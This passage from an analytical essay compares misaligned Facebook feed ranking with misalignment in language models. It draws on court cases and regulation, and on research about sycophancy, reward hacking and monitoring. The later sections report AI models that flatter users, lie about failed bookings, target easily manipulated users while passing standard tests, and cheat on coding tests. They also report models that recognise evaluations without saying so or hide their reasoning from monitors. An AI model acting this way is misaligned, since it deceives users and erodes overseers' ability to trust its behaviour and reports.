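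Dung draws five lessons from the boat and the chatbot: misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect, it can be hard to fix, it occurs under quite different training methods, it tends to make a system less useful, and developers who use machine learning should expect some degree of it by default. He accepts that two examples are a small sample and that other cases might look different.

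The lesson about usefulness matters most here because it is one of his two main reasons for thinking the risk from general AI might be low. (The other is that a more capable model may learn more from people's corrections.) If misaligned systems are less useful, companies have less reason to release them, just as few people would buy a self-driving car that gave their safety a lower priority than they do.

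Facebook's feed does not fit this claim well. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025 (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The ranked feed surely contributed, since people who switched to a chronological feed in the 2020 election experiment spent much less time on the platform. If the feed was misaligned, that did not stop it from being one of the most profitable products ever made.

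Dung could fairly reply that the feed isn't a counterexample because it was aligned with what Meta wanted, but that reply makes his reason for optimism much weaker. A company has reason to hold back a product when the harm falls on the company, as when a chatbot invents legal citations and quickly annoys the people paying for it. But Facebook's users pay nothing, its customers are advertisers, and if the feed makes politics nastier, the harm falls partly on people who have never opened an account.

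Revenue is a crude test, though, because it also reflects ad targeting and the fact that users' friends are already on the platform. Meta might have earned even more with a better feed. Many users also found the ranking useful, and on Twitter they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Dung himself puts limited weight on usefulness for very capable systems, because a system that concealed its faults would look useful until those faults mattered.

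### What Facebook changed, and when

Facebook has replaced its feed's objective more than once. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2019 that it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also acted against clickbait and begun to favor posts shared by friends over posts from publishers.

Some of these changes reduced engagement. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. The company was therefore considering more than short-term engagement.

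In January 2018, Mosseri announced the replacement, a system of "meaningful social interactions" that counted comments far more heavily than likes. The company said publicly that the change was for users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz reported that it was also worried because people had been commenting and sharing less during 2017. Both motives could be sincere, and both were reasons to adopt the same formula.

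According to Hagey and Horwitz, a team of Facebook's own data scientists soon wrote that the algorithm change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Publishers and political parties had noticed that outrage drew comments and shares, and were adjusting what they posted. An internal report from April 2019 described a party in Poland that had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Other Facebook researchers found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

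The staff also proposed removing the boost for posts that the software expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook did so for posts about civic and health matters in the spring of 2020. But according to an internal memo from that April, Zuckerberg was unwilling to apply the change broadly if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the measure in question. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the two reporters that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company has a team to deal with it.

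The angry-face reaction has a similar history. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in October 2021 that Facebook began counting it as five likes in 2017, the same as a heart. In 2019, company data scientists confirmed that posts attracting it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook reduced its weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't fall.

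| When | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Some years before 2019 | Facebook stops maximizing clicks | Clickbait |
| About 2017 | It drops time spent as a criterion | Concern about passive viewing |
| January 2018 | It gives heavy weight to comments, reactions and reshares | Concern about well-being, and falling participation |
| Spring 2020 | It removes the boost for long reshare chains, on civic and health posts only | Internal research |
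| September 2020 | It stops counting the angry reaction | Internal research |

If Facebook's announcement was sincere, the 2018 feed was misaligned in Dung's sense, because the company wanted warm conversations between friends and the formula produced more quarreling. People inside the company knew this by April 2019 at the latest. Its chief executive then declined a broader fix because he wanted to protect the engagement measure. From that point, the quarreling was a result the company had chosen, on balance, to accept.

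The angry reaction fits neither explanation well. Removing it did not reduce activity, so a company that only wanted engagement had no reason to keep it for three years. Presumably nobody knew this until somebody tested it, and managers who expected activity to fall were not eager to run the test. Some of the delay may also have been ordinary inertia in a large organization.

### LeCun and Russell on Facebook

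LeCun's account of Facebook's objectives comes from an argument with Russell on Facebook in the autumn of 2019. LeCun had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Several other researchers joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

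Russell began with a hypothetical robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and it has a button that disables that person. Its best strategy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell's point was that the robot needs neither hatred nor a survival instinct to do this.

LeCun thought the example would matter only if people were clever enough to build such a machine and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. He expected designers to include safeguards in the objective and to keep a way of adding more when something unforeseen went wrong. If that failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a specialized machine to stop it. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which he agreed was true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out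 the brakes.

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, similarly asked why we would build machines that are not aligned with our values. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." His first example was social media software that maximizes clicks. He also mentioned photo-labeling software that minimizes its total number of errors, and fossil fuel companies that maximize profit.

LeCun replied that these problems had nothing to do with AI as such. Governments have long had to use laws, contracts and penalties to give corporations incentives that serve the public. He argued that the important thing is being able to change an objective quickly when problems appear, and gave Facebook's move away from clicks and time spent as an example.

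Russell said that this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped when the objective turned out to be wrong. He wrote that its platform was "not super-smart but it is super-powerful," since it reached billions of people for hours a day, and yet the company had given it the wrong objective. He thought it fortunate that Facebook could reset the objective, but presumed that the software was still optimizing a fixed one. He added that "we cannot switch it off" because it belonged to a corporation built to maximize profit.

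LeCun called the Facebook story unremarkable, saying that bad side effects emerge and people take measures to correct them. He thought he and Russell probably agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update the incentives. He suggested that they differed on the risk of accidentally building something that had enough power to threaten humanity's existence and a bad objective that nobody could modify. He also objected that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous.

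Russell's reply does refute one of LeCun's arguments, that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful system a bad objective. By his own account, LeCun's employer, Facebook, a competent company, had picked objectives it later had to abandon. It doesn't matter here whether Facebook was careless or greedy, because in either case a safeguard can be obviously desirable and still be missing.

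It's less clear that Facebook's objective was "wrong" in the sense Russell needs. He takes the company's decision to drop clicks as an admission of error. But clickbait also drives users away in the long run, so the company may have dropped clicks to make more money. In that case, the proxy would have failed to serve its designers' goal, as in Dung's account, but the failure would have little to do with harm to society.

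LeCun showed that a company can replace the objective of software it controls, and that Facebook had done so voluntarily, but not that the new objective was any good. The shift he cited, toward posts from friends, was part of the 2018 overhaul. Facebook's researchers had documented its side effects before he wrote, but the public learned of their findings two years after he did so. The change he presented as a correction had replaced one faulty proxy with another, roughly as Russell had guessed.

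Nothing in the feed's software would stop an engineer from turning off the ranking in an afternoon. Russell's remark about switching it off means that nobody with the power to do so has a reason to. LeCun's answer is the right one to consider here, because he said that laws exist to change such reasons. He also admitted that laws sometimes fail to restrain corporations and governments, and called this a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

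Russell also replied that laws work fairly well for pollution because inspectors can measure it and governments can tax it, whereas changes in what people believe or want are very hard to measure. Researchers have had difficulty measuring the effects of feeds, which supports his point.

### What the courts decided

American courts have begun to test whether the law can do what LeCun expected of it. In October 2023, 33 state attorneys general sued Meta over harm to young users. According to Fortune's *A bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general is suing Meta* (2023), they alleged that Meta had knowingly built features that encourage compulsive use, including "likes," image filters, infinite scroll and algorithms meant to keep people on the platform. Thousands of families, school districts and local governments brought similar suits against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap.

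The first of the personal cases to reach a verdict ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. A young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Jurors found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported. The jury split 10–2 on the negligence questions and also found that the companies had acted with malice, according to the Daily Journal (2026). Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of both.

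Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app," while Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

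There has been no second verdict in that series. The next trial was to test the claims of two teenagers who said they started using YouTube at about three and the other platforms at about nine. They blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. TikTok and YouTube settled first, and Meta settled as the trial was beginning, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled within days, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

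The states' case went to trial in August 2026, and Meta settled just over a week later. It agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The settlement meant Zuckerberg never had to testify in that trial.

Before the trial stopped, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified about children under 13, whom Meta bans. According to *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), he said that the company has some of the world's most sophisticated technology for finding fake accounts, but that it had "no goals, no metrics" for finding suspected children. A lawyer for the states also questioned Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, about a feature that reminds teenagers to take a break. Very few teenagers used it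 when they had to turn it on themselves. Instagram turned it on by default for teenagers in 2024, though they can still swipe the reminder away.

These cases are better evidence about what the companies knew and wanted than about what social media does to adolescents in general. Large studies disagree on the general effect, and a jury's verdict about one young woman can't settle it. The cases also don't isolate the effect of ranking, since autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications would work on a chronological feed too. The more strongly the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the companies acted knowingly, the less their case supports Russell. News From The States reported that Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, said Meta "intentionally exploited kids for profit" although its own research had confirmed the harm. If Schwalb is right, the designers were at fault,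 because the software was aligned with what they wanted.

The Los Angeles verdict falls short of that. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Under California law, willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety is enough for malice, so that finding doesn't require that the companies meant to hurt children. The documents suggest something close to this about Facebook's feed after 2019: nobody intended it to make politics angrier, but people in charge learned that it was doing so and put something else first.

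### What regulators have required

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's main terms. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide like counts from these users, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and pay for an independent auditor who can report directly to the states. Most of the changes last ten years and apply only in the United States.

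So the law can switch Facebook off, at least for American teenagers in the middle of the night. The settlement reduces how long teenagers spend with the feed but leaves the feed's objective as it was. Béjar compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to target them, but the usual one stays on unless they do. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that he was disappointed the deal doesn't turn recommendation algorithms off by default.

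Meta also made some of its concessions depend on its rivals. The daily limit falls to one hour, and the nighttime block grows to nine hours, only if other platforms accept similar terms. Route Fifty's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) adds that the states will receive only about 70% of the money unless TikTok and YouTube also agree. These conditions may be a bargaining tactic, or they may reflect a real constraint, since a company that makes its product less absorbing on its own may lose teenagers to a competitor.

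The European Union has gone further in regulating how platforms rank content. Since 2023 its Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems pose to minors, elections and public health. Since July 2025, rules under Britain's Online Safety Act have required platforms to keep certain harmful material out of the feeds they recommend to children. American states have less room to pass such laws. Jackson notes that some observers objected to the Meta settlement because they believed its terms would not survive constitutional scrutiny if a law or a court had imposed them.

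Financial penalties have mostly been small next to Meta's revenue. Meta's $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equals about eleven minutes of its revenue. The settlement with the states, spread over ten years, comes to less than 1% of revenue a year. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned false promises about users' privacy. Schuettler reports that Meta's shares were up 2% after the announcement. Meta said it would appeal.

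### A hard problem or a weak incentive?

The same question has come up about chatbots. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The editor Clara Collier reviewed it critically. A reply to her, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, led to a long dispute in the comments on an internet forum.

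One of the book's defenders summed up part of its case as an argument from experience: AI systems have repeatedly got around their safeguards, so there is little reason to expect the next ones to hold. Collier read this as a point about human fallibility, which the defender strongly denied. He said past failures might mean that the people involved were incompetent or that the problem is hard, and he was sure it is hard because many of his smartest friends had worked on it for years.

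Collier answered that she could think of many cases of people dismissing worrying behavior in AI, but few of people failing to align an existing system because it was technically too hard. Developers had fixed the notorious cases, such as Microsoft's chatbot calling itself Sydney and threatening users, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler." She attributed the extreme flattery of one OpenAI model to conflicting incentives at the company. Other faults looked fairly easy to fix, since some models already showed them much less than others. She concluded that, if the past is our guide, we have little to fear technically but will "manage to screw things up anyway," through laziness or a desire for power.

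Another participant offered a harder case. Several models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2025 cheated on programming tasks, for instance by getting code to pass its tests without doing what the customer wanted. The developers knew about this before release and couldn't fix it in time, even though it caused problems for their customers. The participant agreed that this didn't show that alignment is extremely hard. Collier thought it was another problem that companies could solve if they made it a priority.

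If a fault persists even though it hurts the developer, that suggests the developer doesn't know how to fix it. We can infer very little about how hard a fault is to fix when the developer profits from it. OpenAI had strong reasons to stop ChatGPT from making things up and still hadn't managed it when Dung wrote, which is decent evidence that the problem is hard. The cheating models are a similar case. Facebook's feed after 2019 is at the other extreme, because the company had remedies that worked and declined to use some of them widely.

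The person in the earlier example gave a 10% chance to the hypothesis of an AI catastrophe, and thought serious harm from feeds 90% likely if it is true and 60% likely if it is false. Suppose they now learn that the company knowingly kept a harmful formula. Companies might well do that whether or not the hypothesis is true, so perhaps the 60% should be 85%. The likelihood ratio then drops from 1.5 to about 1.06, and the harm raises the person's probability for the hypothesis from 10% to only about 10.5%.

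The same history is much stronger evidence for a hypothesis about companies. Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that AI developers will leave profitable faults in place for years after learning of them. If they think Facebook's conduct was 80% likely if technology companies behave this way and 30% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7 and their confidence rises from 50% to 73%. These numbers are also invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

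Some of the feed's problems were still technical. Nobody knows how to measure whether a post benefited someone, which is why Facebook kept moving from one proxy to another. A company with the best intentions would have had the same difficulty, though it would probably have acted faster on what its researchers told it.

### Would AI developers correct their faults sooner?

Facebook's researchers detected the side effects of the 2018 formula within about a year, but outsiders learned of them only in 2021, through a leak. AI developers can likewise know about harms before outsiders do when they alone hold their test results and the records of how people use their models. In one respect, outsiders can check chatbots more easily than they can check other people's feeds, because anyone can question a model and publish the answer, as users did with Sydney.

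A company can also announce a fix without solving the problem. Yaël Eisenstat of the Cybersafety Research Center, who used to work at Facebook, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that her organization had audited dozens of safety tools from Meta and other companies and found that most fell short. Béjar praised the settlement's rules on age checks because they set targets and require independent testing. He wants Meta "measured on effectiveness, not effort." There is no obvious reason to use a different standard for a company that says it has made a chatbot safer.

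Competition probably affects AI developers at least as much as it affects Meta. A developer that delays a model for months to remove a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. If users enjoy the fault, as with flattery, removing it may lose customers even without a delay.

A fault in a language model can be harder to fix than one in a recommender system. Facebook stopped rewarding anger by changing one number in a formula. LeCun argued that future machines would likewise be much easier to control than people or corporations, because engineers could modify their objectives directly. But a language model has no line of code that sets how truthful it is. OpenAI had to train ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, and what it learned often didn't carry over to questions the raters never saw. An AI developer could therefore be slower than Facebook to fix a fault, even if it had better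 motives.

In the exchange with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, agreed that societies correct bad incentives as they go, but pointed out that this worked because mistakes used to be limited and local. As companies and machines become more powerful, they get better at exploiting gaps in the rules, and each mistake does more harm, so there is less time to react. Facebook took more than two years to stop counting the angry reaction after it adopted the 2018 formula, and another six years to agree to the states' terms, delays that were tolerable only because a feed does its damage slowly.

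## Which features of recommender systems are shared by general AI?

Engineers train both feeds and chatbots on proxy objectives, companies serve both to enormous numbers of people, and hardly anyone can see how either works. These features all played some part in the harm that feeds did, or at least in how long it went unnoticed. But a shared feature matters only if it works the same way in chatbots, and researchers can now check this on language models.

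### From clicks to ratings

In a feed, the proxy went wrong because people don't always value the posts they react to. Milli and colleagues showed that on Twitter, the posts people reacted to were angrier than the ones they valued. Language models acquire a similar proxy late in their training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By then, the model has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The company asks people to compare pairs of answers and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. It then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

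A reward model does much the same job as a feed's ranker, since it turns a predicted human reaction into a score. The similarity is closest in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers to a question (ten, for example), software sorts them by predicted rating, and the user sees the top one. This works like a feed that shows only one post, except that the software also writes the posts.

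Comparing two answers takes more thought than clicking on a thumbnail, so ratings are probably the better proxy. But people like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings can become sycophantic, which means it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

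Take a user who states a false belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model would agree in 20% of its answers, and that the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every answer that corrects the user. With best-of-ten sampling, the user gets a sycophantic answer whenever at least one of the ten agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. RLHF has a more gradual effect:

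new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^β

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how much weight the training gives to high scores relative to keeping the model close to the original.

| β | Agrees, if the original model agreed 20% of the time | Agrees, if it agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | 65% | 7% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |

A model that was nearly certain of the facts to begin with is partly protected.

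Real scores vary from answer to answer. Shapira and colleagues proved that, in general, training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreement and e^(β × score) are positively correlated across the answers the original model might give. A few rare answers with extreme scores can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if agreeing answers don't score higher on average. Training amplifies the bias but doesn't create it, so it must come from the raters. In experiments, they found that gaps in reward between agreeing and other answers were common and predicted whether a model would become more or less sycophantic. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, which is roughly the closest RLHF equivalent to setting the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero.

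### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, OpenAI partly fixed the problem by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

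OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong with an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each signal affects the result. This is very similar to the weighted sum that a recommender system uses to rank a feed. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

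OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later described as "the wrong call." Facebook's managers had also trusted a metric over their own researchers, but they took years to change course, while OpenAI took days. It probably helped that anyone could see the flattery in their own chats.

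This episode is a clearer example of misalignment in Dung's sense than any in the history of feeds, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy and the company withdrew a version that its test users had liked. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test of the thumbs signal alone.

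*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot was trained to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can leave on a message. Researchers randomly assigned users of a live chatbot to an ordinary version or to one of two versions trained partly on this signal. The moderately trained version got 9.7% more hearts than the ordinary version, and the aggressively trained one got 28% more. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressively trained version also began to end conversations for no good reason, perhaps because people tend to leave a heart on a warm goodbye. Like a ranker, then, a language model trained on reactions gets more of them and can find odd ways to do it. The number of hearts doesn't show whether users were better or worse off.

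*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a system rewarded for people's later reactions can also gain by changing what they want, as in the earlier example of the moderate and extreme user. A company that made this change would have to check whether satisfaction rose because the system served its users better or because it made their preferences easier to satisfy.

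### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for worse things than flattery. Carroll had earlier led the work on preference shifts in simulated recommenders. This time the researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations began from about 128,000 different situations, of four kinds:

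| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Approval | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
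| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The model learned all this within a few rounds of training, even though it went against its safety training. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The smoking case comes closest to Russell's third premise. The model's advice changed what the user did, which led to better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit this setup is unrealistic, since it assumes people who take the bad advice are immediately pleased with it. In the drug and politics cases, the model didn't need to change the user, because its approval earned a good rating right away.

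The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first situation easy to manipulate, and put hints about this in the users' background information. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Averages can also hide harm to a small group in experiments on feeds, so the small effects found there don't rule out serious harm to a few people.

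Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking case, though, the model stopped claiming success and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

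No real people took part, so the experiment can't show how often real ratings would reward such behavior. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it. The danger is greater when a company trains on ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Competing for an audience

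Companies and campaigns also use language models to write persuasive messages. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when training rewards success with an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions at a time. GPT-4o-mini, playing twenty people with different personalities, chose between them.

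The researchers trained each model on the winning versions and, in the variant shown below, also on the audience's stated reasons. For each task, they then used GPT-4o to flag misleading claims in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news articles.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
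| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The falsehoods were often minor. One sales pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

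The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the first row, where the share of misleading posts rose from under 2% to under 5%. Success doesn't always require dishonesty, since Llama's posts became more accurate and still won more often. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often. But El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behavior, and nine of their ten comparisons got worse, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful.

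El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The descriptions that persuaded simulated customers therefore also persuaded real ones, at least for electronics. It is unknown whether the false claims contributed to this preference.

In both recommender systems and language models, an audience's reactions can decide what gets reinforced, and accuracy counts only if the audience notices it. But a language model can also make up new falsehoods, while a recommender system can only promote those that somebody has already posted.

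### A model that can represent what people value

A click predictor needs to represent only what helps it predict clicks. It may learn that someone watches gambling videos late at night without representing whether the person wishes they could stop. A general model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including much about regret, flattery and addiction. When asked what a good friend would say to a gambler, the model will usually give a sensible answer.

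Even the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment kept this ability, since they still gave good advice to the 98% of users who were hard to manipulate. The language models that judged the replies also recognized most of the harmful ones about drugs and politics, though they often missed the subtler ones about bookings.

Developers can therefore write down what they want in ordinary language, as OpenAI does in its guidelines, and train a model to follow it, which feed engineers in the 2010s couldn't do. So the crudest form of the proxy problem, in which the software has no representation of what its objective leaves out, mostly doesn't apply to general AI.

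But a system can represent what people value without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand a victim well. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so this doesn't prove that the models were motivated by users' well-being, but it does show that a model can appeal to users' well-being while harming them. A general model should be easier to direct than a click predictor, but a badly directed one has more knowledge of people that could be used to harm them.

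### One model, many users

Feeds did some of their harm because they reached so many people. When Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018, feeds around the world changed at the same time, and political parties and publishers began rewriting their posts to suit it. ChatGPT has a similar reach. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a great many people now depend on one system for guidance, including deeply personal advice.

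When many people rely on one model, the errors they receive are correlated. Suppose a million people ask the same question, which an adviser gets wrong 5% of the time. If they ask a million advisers who err independently, the number of people who get a wrong answer will almost always be within 1,000 of 50,000. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that everybody is. The expected number of errors is 50,000 in both cases, but correlation makes extreme outcomes more likely.

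How much it matters that many people use the same model depends on the harm. A million people with the same bad recipe are about as badly off as a million people with different bad recipes. But a million savers who sell the same shares on the same day could cause a crash, whereas scattered mistakes would partly cancel out. People also catch errors by asking someone else, which doesn't help if the other person asked the same model. However, one shared fault is easier to notice and fix than a million separate ones. For example, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for every user in about a day.

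Checking a model's answer with a rival company's model may not help much, because the two may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that the models share much of their training text, learn from similar human feedback and have similar designs.

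These correlations are less impressive than they look. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the outcomes are yes, the errors of two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1 will correlate at 0.75. The baseline would be lower for better forecasters, but still above zero. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we think independence would look like, and on which models and questions we compare.

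A shared system can work well for each user and still be bad for the group. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule may look like the best choice to every decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. If all employers use the same rule, every employer rejects an applicant whom the rule wrongly rejects. But Peng and Garg found in 2024 that a shared rule can also help applicants find suitable matches, although it makes outcomes more variable for people at high risk.

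When a system reaches many people, even a small effect on each person can be important overall. Reach alone can't turn a mild harm into a catastrophe, and billions of people used feeds for years without one. People who use the same model also don't always get the same answer, as the 2% experiment showed.

### What can anyone see inside?

Outsiders knew very little about how feeds worked because companies kept their formulas and internal research secret. The engineers knew much more, since they could read the weights, look up the predicted probabilities for any post and test a different formula. They couldn't easily explain why a neural network predicted more comments for one post than another, but it mattered more that they didn't know how months of such posts would affect people.

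OpenAI also did not announce the GPT-4o update to users in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. The two industries look much alike in their limited openness with users.

The software's internal workings matter more for general AI than for recommender systems. A feed's ranker produces a set of probabilities and has no way to tell a test from ordinary use, but a frontier model may be able to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognized a test, although it didn't mention this in its answers. If a model can recognize tests, its good behavior in a test is weaker evidence about what it will do elsewhere.

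The researchers' method uses two copies of the model. One turns a snapshot of internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a description in English. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the numbers. Training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means. The descriptions also revealed traits of the user that the model had inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. A model that tracks such traits has some of what it would need to treat gullible people differently.

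Nobody could read a feed's ranker in this way in the 2010s. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding neural networks and toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that as problems become harder to catch by reading what models write, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect models' internal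 activity directly.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar turn a year earlier, which Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata does not share their pessimism about complete explanations, and reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers at the company Goodfire can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but ordinary design improvements raised the share that did to 99% or more. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, someone who knows what each neuron responds to still has to work out what the whole network will do.

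When people call both feeds and frontier models black boxes, they are describing rather different problems. The history of feeds is a good reason to worry that companies will withhold bad news, but it provides very little evidence about whether we can trust a model's behavior in a test.

### Feeds and chatbots converge

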